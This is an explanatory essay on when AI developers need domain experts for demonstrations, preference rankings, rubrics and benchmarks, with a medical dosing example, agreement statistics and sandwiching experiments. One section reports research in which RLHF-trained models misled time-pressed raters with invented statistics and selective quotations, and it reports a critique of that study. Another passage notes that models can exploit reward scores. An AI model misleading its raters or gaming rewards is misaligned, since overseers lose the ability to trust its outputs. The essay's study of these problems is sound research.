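# Using domain experts efficiently in AI training: when their judgment is needed and how to keep it intact

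## Where human judgment enters the training of an AI model

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece from the text before it. Developers build such a model in two stages. The first, pretraining, fits the model to a very large body of text. The resulting base model can continue a document but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a base model that continues a question about the capital of France with questions about Germany and Italy. The second stage, post-training, turns the base model into an assistant using examples of good answers and judgments about which answers are better, many of which people supply.

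Some of these people are generalist raters, paid workers who grade outputs on many subjects without special training in them. Others are domain experts: doctors, lawyers, scientists and engineers whose training and practice let them judge work by the standards of their field. Data companies supply both from a large, changing contractor pool. Experts are scarce, so it matters when in the process a developer uses them.

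A single medical question can pass through all of these points. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes one from a set of about 20,000 medical training examples. A 50-year-old man weighing 65 kg has severe metabolic acidosis, which means his blood is dangerously acidic. His base deficit, a measure of how much base the blood lacks, is 40 milliequivalents per litre (mEq/L). How much sodium bicarbonate should he receive in the first four hours? The usual formula multiplies the deficit by body weight and by 0.3, which gives 780 mEq. Anyone can check that multiplication, but it takes a clinician to know not to give that dose. The reference answer recommends about 150 mEq, because correcting the whole deficit quickly can itself harm the patient.

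### Writing an answer

People contribute their judgment most directly by writing demonstrations. A person writes the answer that the model should give, and developers train the model to reproduce it, which is called supervised fine-tuning. The writer decides everything in the answer. For a medical question, that includes the dose, the warning, the order of the explanation, and the tone.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described how OpenAI used human demonstrations to train InstructGPT, whose training method others then copied. The company hired about 40 contractors, assembled demonstrations for some 13,000 prompts, and trained the model on them 16 times. A bicarbonate answer in such a set affects later outputs only by making the model more likely to write similar text for similar prompts, and nobody can list the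 later answers it changed.

Models have since taken over most of this writing. According to Lambert, stronger models now produce better training answers at scale than most human writers can, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems.

### Choosing between outputs

A person can also make a comparative judgment, picking the better of two model outputs without scoring either. If one output recommends all 780 mEq at once and the other recommends 400, a clinician would approve neither but would pick the second. As Lambert points out, the preferred answer in such data is often not correct, only better than the alternative. The choice may also hide how strong the preference was, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists as a weakness of this format.

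Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns such choices into training. In reinforcement learning a model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt receives a score, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is the reward. People cannot score hundreds of thousands of attempts, so developers first train a reward model: a second model that takes in a prompt and a response and puts out one number, a prediction of how well people would like the response. If r(A) and r(B) are its numbers for two responses to the same prompt, then its estimate of the chance that a person prefers A is

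P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the reward model gives two responses equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises a response's chance to about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until it assigns high probability to the choices people made.

For InstructGPT, raters ranked four to nine outputs for each of 33,000 prompts, which gave 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt. The reward model trained on these rankings only once, because repeated passes made it fit the particular examples at the expense of the general pattern. It then scored 256,000 new responses to 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. Each ranking therefore influenced later outputs through scores that thousands of other rankings also helped to set.

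That score only approximates the raters' approval, and a model trained hard enough to raise it can find responses that score well without being good. The InstructGPT team therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward when the model drifted too far from its starting point. The team could also repeat the cycle, collecting new comparisons on the current best model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes this repetition as normal in production. Older comparisons become less useful with each cycle because they judge the outputs of a model that has since been replaced.

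The InstructGPT raters were generalists. OpenAI chose them for their skill at spotting sensitive content and their agreement with its researchers, and the screening did not test their knowledge of medicine or law. None of the 19 who answered a survey held a doctorate.

### Writing criteria and computing a reward

A rubric is a list of criteria, often weighted, that someone uses to score an output. The rubric for the bicarbonate question has seven. The two essential criteria are that the response applies the formula and that it recommends about 150 mEq over four hours. The three important ones are that it explains why the first correction is only partial, shows the arithmetic, and uses the patient's own values. An optional criterion covers the severity of the acidosis. The last criterion covers a pitfall, which is failing to mention the risk of overcorrection.

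During training, an LLM judge, a language model that grades outputs in place of a person, decides whether a response meets each criterion. In one version of the method, the reward is the sum of the weights of the criteria met, divided by the total of all the weights. Gunjal and colleagues set the weights at 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall, so the weights of the seven criteria add up to 5.3. A response that calculates 780 mEq correctly but then recommends giving all of it can earn points for the formula, the arithmetic, the patient's values and the severity. These points total 2.7, which gives a reward of 0.51. Read strictly, the arithmetic criterion also requires the adjusted dose, and a judge that reads it that way gives a reward of 0.38. Whoever sets the weights and wording therefore decides how much reward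 the model loses for recommending a dose five times too large.

These decisions get far more use than a ranking does, because a comparison of two responses applies only to those two. Gunjal and colleagues drew 16 responses from the model for each prompt and graded all 16 against the same rubric. In *Autorubric* (2026), a training run on instruction-following prompts with expert-curated criteria made five passes with eight responses per prompt, so it applied each criterion about 40 times. The LLM judge gave roughly 95,000 verdicts in total, which cost about $12. If a developer kept the same rubrics for 25 such runs, each criterion would be used about 1,000 times, often on responses from models that did not exist when the expert wrote it.

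GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, drafted the bicarbonate rubric from the reference answer, so expert knowledge could enter only through that answer. Gunjal and colleagues tested how much this matters by training a small model on prompts from HealthBench, a medical test set from OpenAI, and scoring it on held-out prompts from the same set. The model scored 35.9% with machine-written rubrics based on reference answers and 34.8% with human-written rubrics. When the machine wrote the rubrics without a reference answer, the score fell to 32.0%. In this experiment, machine drafting did not visibly lower the score as long as the machine had a good answer to draft from. *ConRub-Med* (2026) removes experts further from the drafting. Three models propose criteria independently, the method keeps those that all three support, and two medical experts rate the clinical relevance of the results.

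### Fixing the test

A test set uses the same kinds of judgment to measure a model. For HealthBench, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria covering 5,000 conversations, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026). Some criteria carry negative points (*EvidenceAgentBench*, 2026), and an LLM judge applies all the criteria. Developers reuse the physicians' decisions each time they test a new model on HealthBench.

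Developers use some human verdicts to test LLM judges. These verdicts are called reference labels, and developers treat them as correct when they score other judgments. HealthBench includes 29,511 judgments of whether a response meets a criterion, each with labels from two to five physicians. *MeditronFO* (2026) used them to check a candidate LLM judge, so each physician's labels had a small influence on which model would grade later responses. The choice of judge can change scores substantially. In the same work, one lenient judge gave an OpenAI model a HealthBench score 16.3 points above the one OpenAI had reported with its own judge.

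Because errors in a test set last so long, its makers often add reviewers and adjudicators to work on other people's judgments. A reviewer checks, edits or approves someone else's verdict, and each such stage is a review layer. For *PhysicianBench* (2026), a set of 100 tasks for AI systems that work in patient records, 11 physician reviewers saw the text before and after every proposed change, and approved or rejected each change with a reason. An adjudicator settles a disagreement between judges by going back to the case instead of counting votes. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes HealthBench Professional, a later OpenAI set, as 525 cases built on clinicians' own queries, each with its own physician-developed rubric. OpenMFM's review of the set, *HealthBench Professional* (2026), reports that at least three physicians adjudicated every example over three phases.

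### From chat answers to professional tasks

The InstructGPT raters mostly said which of several general-purpose answers they preferred. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) trace the later move towards written criteria. Until about 2023, developers largely treated quality as a single, indivisible thing. Reinforcement learning then proved very effective in mathematics and coding, where a program can check the result, which exposed the lack of any such check for open-ended work. Written criteria filled part of that gap.

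The paid work changed too. *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills.’* (Angelo, 2026) describes Mercor, a company that recruits bankers, lawyers and other professionals as contractors to grade AI-written financial memos and legal briefs against detailed rubrics. Mercor also builds a public benchmark from expert-written tasks and the same kind of rubric. Cost is another reason for the change. Lambert estimates that a single preference judgment costs a dollar or more from a person, sometimes over ten, and less than a cent from a machine. He finds that people remain essential for establishing correct answers and for tasks at the edge of what models can do.

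### Measuring agreement

The simplest way to compare two judges is percent agreement, the share of items on which they give the same verdict. The InstructGPT raters agreed 72.6% of the time. Percent agreement means little without an estimate of how often the judges would agree by chance.

Suppose two raters each mark the same 100 answers as pass or fail. Each fails 10, and only 2 answers appear on both lists of failures. They therefore both pass 82 answers and agree on 84 of the 100, which sounds respectable. But two people who each failed 10 answers at random would, on average, both pass 81 (0.9 × 0.9) and both fail 1 (0.1 × 0.1), so chance alone produces agreement on 82. Kappa is a measure of agreement that subtracts this part:

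kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.11

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The kappa in the example is low because, of the 18 answers that at least one rater failed, both raters failed only 2. When raters choose between two outputs, chance agreement is only about 50%, ignoring ties and assuming that raters favor neither position on the screen. On those assumptions, the 72.6% agreement from InstructGPT corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45, far higher than the kappa in the example, where raw agreement was 84%. Raw agreement and kappa differ most when failures are rare, as dangerous errors from a good model usually are.

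Neither measure shows that anyone is right. Two generalist raters who both accept the 780 mEq dose agree completely.

### Spending a fixed number of expert hours

Suppose a developer can buy 100 hours of a physician's time, and assume for illustration that a careful choice between two answers takes 5 minutes and writing a rubric takes 30. The physician could then make 1,200 choices or write 200 rubrics. With eight responses per prompt and five passes, the rubrics would grade 8,000 responses in one training run, while 1,200 choices are few compared with the 33,000 prompts with ranked responses used to train InstructGPT. This favours rubrics, but reusing a rubric also repeats its mistakes. Other choices can outweigh a wrong one, but a wrong dose in a rubric criterion trains the model in the wrong direction every time the judge applies it. In a test set, the same error lowers the score of every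 model that gives the right dose. The physician might do more good by writing reference answers for a machine to work from, deciding cases on which other judges disagree, or checking the LLM judge.

The physician's verdict may also change on its way to the model. Generalist raters can outvote it, a reviewer can edit it, and an LLM judge can apply a criterion more loosely than its author intended. Dilution is the loss of accuracy or content in an expert's judgment when people or systems that know less handle it in these ways. A developer with a fixed number of expert hours has to decide both where to use them and how to handle the verdicts afterwards.

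## When only an expert can judge the output

A judgment needs a domain expert when a careful non-expert with time, a search engine and help from an AI model still can't reliably reach the right verdict. The result of this test can depend on who counts as the non-expert, how long they have, which tools they can use and how often they must be right, so a developer has to settle these before applying it.

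For example, a generalist rater given the bicarbonate question, a calculator and five minutes would confirm that the formula gives 780 mEq and approve the dose. With an hour and a medical reference work, the same rater would probably find the advice to correct only part of the deficit, and a current model would probably offer it unprompted. A careful generalist may therefore be able to judge the answer without a clinician.

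To run the test, a developer takes a sample of items with trusted reference labels and measures how often non-experts with help reach the label, and how often an expert who had no part in setting it does. The wider the gap, the stronger the case for paying experts. If the expert reaches the label on 90% of items and non-experts on 60%, the expert gives 30 more correct verdicts per 100 items. If both rates are 60%, the expert adds nothing, and many of the items may have no settled answer. The developer must also measure how often each group catches the errors that matter, because when 5 answers in 100 are dangerous, a rater who approves everything is right 95% of the time but catches none of the dangerous answers.

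The test needs reference labels, which in most fields have to come from experts. A developer can therefore learn whether the next ten thousand items need an expert only after experts have judged the first few hundred. The exceptions are fields where later events supply the label, as when surgery confirms a diagnosis.

### Three roles for an expert

An expert who judges a model's output may detect errors, set the standard for good work, or answer for the decision. Suppose a model drafts prescriptions in a hospital. Detecting errors means noticing that a drug will harm a patient with failing kidneys. Setting the standard means deciding how much risk of bleeding is acceptable in exchange for a lower risk of stroke. Answering for the decision means signing the prescription and facing the patient, the regulator or the court if it goes wrong.

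Each role calls for different evidence. An experiment that compares accuracy can show who detects errors better, but not who should set the standard, because measuring accuracy already requires a standard. To argue that experts should set it, a developer has to show that the people who rely on the work want it judged by the profession's standard and that outsiders would choose a different one. Law, licences and contracts determine who is responsible for the work. They may require a physician to sign even if a model catches more errors, so the requirement is not evidence that the physician catches any.

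### The argument by premises

The general case for expert judgment has four premises:

- Errors in the output look plausible to a careful outsider.
- No cheap check would expose them.
- The standard of good work is partly unwritten, so nobody can hand it to the outsider as instructions.
- Feedback comes late or never, so the outsider cannot learn from results or wait for them.

If all four premises hold, only someone who already knows the standard can judge the output. If any of them is false, there is a way to manage without that person. Any reader can spot obvious errors, anyone can run an existing check, an outsider can follow a written standard, and a developer who gets quick feedback can try the output and see whether it works.

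The premises hold to very different degrees for different kinds of work.

| Work | Errors look plausible | No cheap check | Standard partly unwritten | Feedback late or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | Yes | False once the proof is in a form that a computer can check | False for correctness, true for whether the theorem is worth proving | False with a proof checker |
| Contract clause | Yes | Largely true: a search finds statutes and cases, but not how a court will read these words | Partly true | True: most clauses never reach a dispute |
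| Treatment plan | Yes | Partly true: guidelines and drug databases catch some errors | Partly true: someone must weigh the guideline against this patient | Hours for blood chemistry, years for many cancers |
| Poem | Yes, for flaws such as a stale image that a new reader finds fresh | True | Almost wholly true | Readers react at once, but a critical reputation can take decades |

The contract clause is the strongest example of output that only an expert can judge. A clause that caps a supplier's liability can read well and still be void under the law that governs the contract, and the client may find out ten years later or not at all. The proof is the weakest example. The treatment plan fits only in part, because software can catch a drug interaction, but choosing between two reasonable treatments for a frail patient still requires a clinician.

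Whether the poem needs an expert judge depends on the developer's aim, which an accuracy experiment can't determine. If the aim is to please ordinary readers, they are the right judges, since they can't be wrong about whether the poem pleases them. If the aim is a poem that a serious editor would print, only people who know that standard can apply it.

A lack of feedback also limits the expert, who cannot learn from results that never arrive. A lawyer who has drafted a thousand clauses that no court has ever read has mostly learned what other lawyers accept. That knowledge is valuable when the goal is to meet the profession's standard, but it is weaker evidence that the clauses would hold up in court.

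### GPQA and the limits of search

GPQA, the best-known attempt to measure the gap between experts and outsiders, is a set of 448 four-option questions written by experts in biology, physics and chemistry. Rein and colleagues designed it so that a web search would not reveal the answers. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarises the results. People who held or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field scored 65%, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes that they recognised in retrospect. Highly skilled people from outside the field scored 34%, although they had unrestricted web access and used it for more than 30 minutes on average.

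Random guessing would score 25%, so the outsiders worked out fewer than 34% of the questions. Suppose a person works out a share k of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. The expected score is k + (1 − k)/4, so a score of 34% gives k = 0.12 and a score of 65% gives k = 0.53. On that assumption, the outsiders worked out about one question in eight, and the experts just over half.

Developers mostly use a subset of 198 questions called GPQA Diamond. It includes only questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-expert checkers got wrong. This selection guarantees a large gap in accuracy between experts and non-experts, so only results on the full set are evidence of how large the gap was.

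GPQA's outsiders could use search but had no capable AI model. GPT-4, OpenAI's model at the time, scored 39%. By 1 September 2026, the best score on Diamond was 95.45%, according to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), and the company had stopped running the test on new models because scores had saturated. An outsider who copied the best model's answers would get about 19 in 20 right, so most of these questions no longer need an expert if the rules allow a 2026 model as well as search. The outsider still could not tell which answers were wrong, and we know the score only because experts wrote the answer key.

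### When training rewards a hurried judge

GPQA's outsiders had to find an answer themselves, but raters in AI training more often judge an answer that a model has already argued for, and a persuasive argument can mislead them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training models on human approval makes this worse.

The researchers trained models to answer two-option questions about long passages, arguing for their choices, and to write programs. Reward models built on human judgments scored the reading answers. For programs, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests, which stood in for a hurried human check. People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes per reading answer, and ten students had ten minutes per program, which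 they could run and test.

After training, the share of outputs that people approved rose by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points on reading, depending on the reward model, and by 14.3 points on programs, but correctness barely changed. People approved 65.1% of wrong reading answers with one of the reward models, up from 41.0%, and 47.9% of wrong programs, up from 29.6%. Some reading answers contained invented statistics or carefully selected quotations. The wrong programs became harder to read, and some passed every test a rater wrote during the session.

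In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report serious faults in the experiment's code. The reward models scored arguments about a story without seeing the story. The training code also cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. A model trained this way can hardly learn to answer correctly, though it can still learn to sound convincing.

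Chandna and colleagues re-ran one of the reading set-ups with the full stories, a newer model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%, the opposite of the original result. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, and the reward no longer rose while correctness fell. This suggests the cuts do not fully explain the original result. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human ratings or re-run the programming task, and they accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead. The effect Wen and colleagues measured is unlikely to be as large in a well-built training run.

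Even at face value, these results provide little evidence about experts. The correct answers to the reading questions came from three to five people who, unlike the raters, had no time limit, and nothing suggests that they had special training. A developer who took the experiment seriously would give raters more time and the right documents before asking whether an expert was necessary.

### What lay raters miss

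Emotional support is a harder case because an answer can do harm without containing a false statement. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 reply to Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice. They wanted to know whether a reply soothed the poster, offered another view of the situation, or endorsed the poster's account of what happened and who was to blame. Endorsement can be deserved, but it can also reinforce a mistaken grievance.

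Two annotators from a university counselling programme marked 60 replies. Ninety-four American adults without that background used a simplified version of the same criteria to mark 90 replies, including those 60, with about three people marking each reply. By majority vote, the lay raters caught 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both trained annotators had marked, or 60%. With so few instances, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 42% to 75%. The lay raters rarely marked endorsement where neither annotator did. They also rated replies in the style of a friend about as helpful as replies in the style of a therapist (2.87 and 2.78 out of 4), although the friendly replies contained more endorsement and less challenge.

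The trained annotators are an unreliable reference. They agreed with each other on endorsement with a kappa of only 0.40, and Chi and colleagues counted as present only what both had marked. Two LLM judges matched the annotators' average rating better than the lay raters did, with kappas of 0.63 and 0.65 on endorsement, against 0.41 for the lay average. A lay rater using such a model might catch much of what these raters missed, so the result does not settle whether the task would still need an expert if lay raters had AI help.

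Experts were harder to replace at an earlier step, when a clinical psychologist helped turn research on emotion into the nine behaviours that everyone then looked for. A developer would never have noticed endorsement from the lay raters' own ratings of helpfulness. The feedback problem also remains, because Chi and colleagues did not measure what happened to anyone who received such a reply.

A smaller comparison in medicine supports the same conclusion. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible*, asked five physicians and ten laypeople to rate three models' answers to 30 patient questions. The physicians saw clear differences between the models, while the laypeople rated all three about equally well. For ChatGPT, the answers that physicians considered more accurate and complete tended to be harder for laypeople to understand. But the physicians rated accuracy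 and potential harm, while the laypeople rated clarity, usefulness and trustworthiness. The results therefore show that popularity with laypeople is a poor substitute for accuracy, but they don't show how well laypeople could judge accuracy with effort.

### Knowledge held in expert communities

*Large language models eroding science understanding* (Collins, Grote and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to think that standards are partly unwritten. No scientist can test every claim that a result depends on, so scientists rely on their sense of whom to trust and what to ignore. They acquire that sense over years among colleagues, mostly face to face. Language models, which learn from text, lack this experience, as do most members of the public.

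For a demonstration, two physicists each needed about ten hours to pick ten papers from viXra, an archive of alternative theories. Their colleagues gave the papers to a customised ChatGPT and told it to treat them as authoritative. It answered questions about gravitational waves and about the fine structure constant, a number that sets the strength of the electromagnetic force. Experts scored the answers shown between 0 and 2 out of 10. The co-authors who were not physicists could not have told these fluent answers from sound ones without help.

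The same demonstration contains evidence against the stronger form of the argument. Ordinary ChatGPT scored between 6 and 10 on the same questions. It had no contact with physicists, but mainstream science dominates its training text, as Collins and colleagues acknowledge. An outsider would have seen the conflict at once by putting the questions to an unaltered model. On settled questions, much of a community's judgment is therefore available in writing.

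In their other trial, which used a less familiar case, they asked a panel of models to write up a discovery by LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, of a black hole of 1,000 solar masses merging with a neutron star of 10. Only one or two models pointed out that a neutron star cannot exceed about 2.5 solar masses. None pointed out that LIGO could not have detected such a heavy pair, because its signal would be too low in frequency. Someone who works with the detector would object immediately. Both facts are published, so the models failed more from not habitually checking whether an event is possible than from a lack of information. Newer models may well have acquired that habit.

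Collins is not a physicist but, after decades among gravitational-wave researchers, twice passed for one in question-and-answer tests. The expertise needed to judge AI outputs does not require a degree in the field, but it may take years among specialists to acquire.

### When an attentive non-expert is enough

The most direct evidence against relying on experts comes from political science. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) took classification tasks from 14 published studies and drew 100 texts from each. A typical task was to decide whether a speech treats climate change as a security threat. The three are PhD students in political science but don't specialize in most of these topics. They and 13 language models coded every text from written instructions, and 165 crowd workers coded smaller sets.

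For three of the studies, Nakamura and colleagues could compare their labels with those of the original annotators, and they disagreed with the annotators no more than with one another. In a second comparison, five specialists with PhDs and work in the relevant areas coded 20 texts from one of two further studies. The language models agreed most on half of these texts and were divided on the other half. Where the models agreed, the specialists agreed with one another 93% of the time, and the PhD students and the models agreed about as well. Where the models were divided, agreement among specialists fell to 60%, which is little better than chance if both answers were equally common.

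If the pattern holds generally, expert time is hard to justify for either clear or contested texts. An attentive non-expert gives clear texts the same label for less money. On contested texts, a specialist's label is only one defensible reading, and a second specialist would often choose the other. A developer who sends every difficult item to one expert may therefore be paying for a confident answer to a question with no single right answer. Telling that kind of disagreement from ordinary error is a separate problem.

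Nakamura and colleagues also found that the kind of non-expert matters a lot. The crowd workers agreed with the PhD students much less than the models did, and much less than the students agreed among themselves. "Attentive" here means having graduate training in a neighbouring field and a stake in the result. Generalist contract raters may resemble the crowd workers more than the students.

The design of the tasks also suited non-experts, because each task had a written rule and two possible labels. The premise that the standards are unwritten mostly didn't hold, since the rules came from published articles by specialists who had already set them. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote one vague rule with clearer definitions and exclusions, agreement among the three students rose from about 0.27 to 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance. The study also measures only agreement, and its comparison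 with specialists uses only 20 texts from each of two studies. The findings don't carry over easily to judging a treatment plan, where the output is long, no rule covers every case, and the worst error may be an omission.

Many professional jobs mix questions that need a domain expert with questions that don't. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports on 24 papers about whether a virus causes breast cancer. The researchers divided a long questionnaire before anyone answered it. Three experts per paper answered the questions that called for deep knowledge of the field, while a single trainee clinician-scientist answered those that needed only research training, such as extracting a paper's details or spotting contradictions in it.

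To test a model, the researchers added its answers to the experts' and checked whether overall agreement fell. It did not fall with GPT-5 or the smaller GPT-5 Nano, so each behaved like one more expert. Two Gemini models too readily accepted that a paper met the criteria for showing that a microbe causes cancer. The models were most persistently weak at appraising methods and finding contradictions within a paper. The researchers had given the questions about contradictions to the trainee, so questions that did not require an expert could still be hard for the models.

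### Sandwiching: measuring how far AI help goes

The test at the start of this section allows the non-expert AI help, and researchers have a standard design for measuring how useful that help is. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, proposed this design, called sandwiching, in 2021. The model's ability lies between that of the non-experts and that of the experts, and the non-experts try to get correct answers by working with the model. Only at the end do researchers consult experts, using their answers as reference labels to judge whether the method worked. Keeping experts out until then imitates a future in which no human expert can check the model.

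A natural way to score such an experiment is the share of the gap that the help closes:

share closed = (assisted accuracy − unaided accuracy) / (expert accuracy − unaided accuracy)

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) reports an early experiment in which people answered difficult questions while chatting with an unreliable model. They did better than either they or the model did alone. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024), two models argued for opposite answers to questions about a story that the human judge could not read. Judges who followed the debate were right 88% of the time, against 60% for judges without it. If an expert would score 100%, the debate closed 70% of the gap between unaided judges and experts.

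The "experts" in that debate were simply people who had read the story. A judge who hasn't read a text can rely on quotations from it, which a computer can confirm are genuine. Quotations can't replace ten years of experience in oncology, because the difficulty lies in knowing what they imply and what is missing. Sandwiching experiments on reading tasks therefore probably overstate how much help would achieve in medicine or law. GPQA offered a more realistic gap in expertise, and Rein and colleagues built it with such experiments in mind.

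The design depends on experts outscoring the model, but current models outscore experts in a growing number of fields. In those fields, the reference labels have to come from something other than expert answers, such as a later outcome or a mechanical check.

### What proofs and tests leave for the expert

Mechanical checks have eliminated some expert work. Lean is a programming language for mathematics with a built-in proof checker, which accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. A referee might need months to read a long proof, but if the proof is written in Lean, no human has to judge the steps.

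A proof checker confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. In Lean, for example, subtraction between natural numbers never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 is 0 and 3 − 5 + 5 is 5. A person who writes a theorem with ordinary subtraction in mind can end up stating and proving a different one. Catching this mistake takes someone who knows both the mathematics and Lean's conventions. That person may only have to read a page of definitions, instead of the hundred pages of argument a referee would have read.

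Software tests raise a similar question, and the answer is often worse. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A model reads a description of the problem and changes the code, which must then pass hidden tests from the original human fix. In 2024 OpenAI had expert engineers review 1,699 candidate problems, three to each, to remove those with unfair tests or vague descriptions.

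OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports what that review missed. The company audited 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they found. Of these problems, 59.4% had serious faults in the tests, the description or both.

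In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a detail of the solution that the description did not. One test imported a function called get_annotation, which the description never named, so a correct repair that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description never mentioned. For example, the tests for one problem covered three faults in a mathematical function, only one of which was in the description.

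OpenAI audited only problems that a model had trouble solving, so the 59.4% fault rate does not apply to the other 362 problems. Even if all of those were sound, about 16% of the whole set would be faulty. Passing results could also be misleading. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning used what it had learned in training about the project's release notes to supply a parameter that the description did not require.

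Three engineers had approved each of these problems in 2024. One likely reason they missed the flaws is that a reviewer who reads a test next to the accepted solution sees that the two fit, and does not think of the many other correct solutions that the test would reject. Models later produced hundreds of these solutions. With the tests, experts no longer had to judge each new attempt, but the tests also preserved the experts' earlier oversights, which took many more hours of expert work to correct.

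### When AI outperforms the experts

Two results from October 2026 concern judgment that people usually regard as the core of expertise. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested research taste, the ability to choose which experiment to run next. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, designed experiments and drew conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Compared with the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts, the model was 2.3 times as efficient with the computing power used for experiments.

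Few people could write down what good research taste consists of, so the premise about unwritten standards seems to hold. The experts still didn't stay ahead, probably because the premise about feedback failed. Every experiment returned a result, and the results showed whose choices were better, so no one had to judge the choices themselves. An unwritten standard keeps experts ahead only where feedback is also slow or absent.

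The second result is from medicine. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes a study in *Science* of the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO. The system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for the physicians, who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%. In an earlier test, reported in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2025), the system scored up to 85.5% on the journal's cases and physicians averaged 20%, but those physicians had no reference materials. Specialists might have done better than generalists on the hard cases, and real patients, unlike simulated ones, may leave out symptoms or refuse tests.

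These scores measure how well the system finds the diagnosis. They don't establish who is accountable when the system is wrong, or how many invasive tests a patient should undergo to raise the chance of a correct answer, which is a question about the standard of care.

They do change what a developer should expect from a physician who checks such a system. If a physician as accurate as those in the 2026 study overruled the system every time they disagreed, only 36% of the final diagnoses on the hard cases would be right. Recognising a good diagnosis is easier than producing one, so a physician who overruled the system only for a specific reason, such as a test result it had misread, could do far better. The 2026 study compared the physicians with the system rather than having them check it, so it doesn't estimate how often they would catch its mistakes.

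## How far experts agree, and how to settle their disagreements

Experts who judge the same output often disagree. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the 60,896 physician verdicts that HealthBench provides for testing LLM judges. The physicians split on 22.5% of cases, most of which had exactly two graders. They passed 77% of responses overall, so two physicians who passed that share at random would split on about 35% of cases. This gives a kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, of only about 0.36. A developer who needs a single reference label for each case has to settle these splits, and the right method depends on what caused them.

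### Slips, unclear standards and differences of opinion

Experts can disagree because one of them makes a mistake, such as misreading a number. They can also disagree because the standard is unclear, so two careful experts may apply different rules. Or they can read the case correctly, understand the question in the same way and still hold different professional opinions.

Clinicians can disagree on the bicarbonate question for any of these reasons. If one misreads 65 kg as 56 kg, a second look will correct the mistake. If two disagree about whether 200 mEq counts as "about 150", they need a more precise definition. Clinicians also disagree about how acidic the blood must become before bicarbonate is worth giving. Rereading or rewording the question won't resolve that disagreement, so the developer should keep both views.

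A developer can measure slips by showing an expert the same cases twice, some weeks apart. If 5% of an expert's yes-or-no verdicts are slips, the expert will contradict the earlier verdict on 9.5% of cases (2 × 0.05 × 0.95). Two experts who slip at this rate but share the same standard and opinions will contradict each other equally often. If two experts with this slip rate disagree on 22.5% of cases, more than half of their disagreement has another cause.

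Borgohain and Mariathas could not make this comparison, because no physician graded the same case twice. They cite a study in which pathologists reread breast biopsies. On cases of atypia, a borderline finding, they repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time, so slips and wavering can account for a lot of the disagreement on difficult cases.

Unclear standards tend to produce disagreements that cluster in certain kinds of cases. In *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), two oncologists labelled 50 cases from a cancer benchmark as supported, partially supported, unsupported or lacking enough information. One matched the benchmark's label every time, and the other matched it on 34 cases. Nine of the 16 mismatches were among the ten cases that the benchmark labelled as lacking information. Careless mistakes would probably have been spread more evenly. One oncologist may have applied the written definitions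 strictly while the other judged by preferred clinical practice.

If the standard is causing the disagreement, rewriting it should raise agreement. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) describes an attempt to label arguments that leave a premise unstated. Agreement among three annotators, on a scale where 0 is chance, rose from 0.018 in the first training set to 0.454 in the third as the researchers refined the guidelines. One change required annotators to write out the premises and the conclusion before choosing a label. One annotator's errors clustered towards the end of sets, which suggested fatigue. Rewording the guidelines would not have fixed that, and the researchers left the annotator out of the final round.

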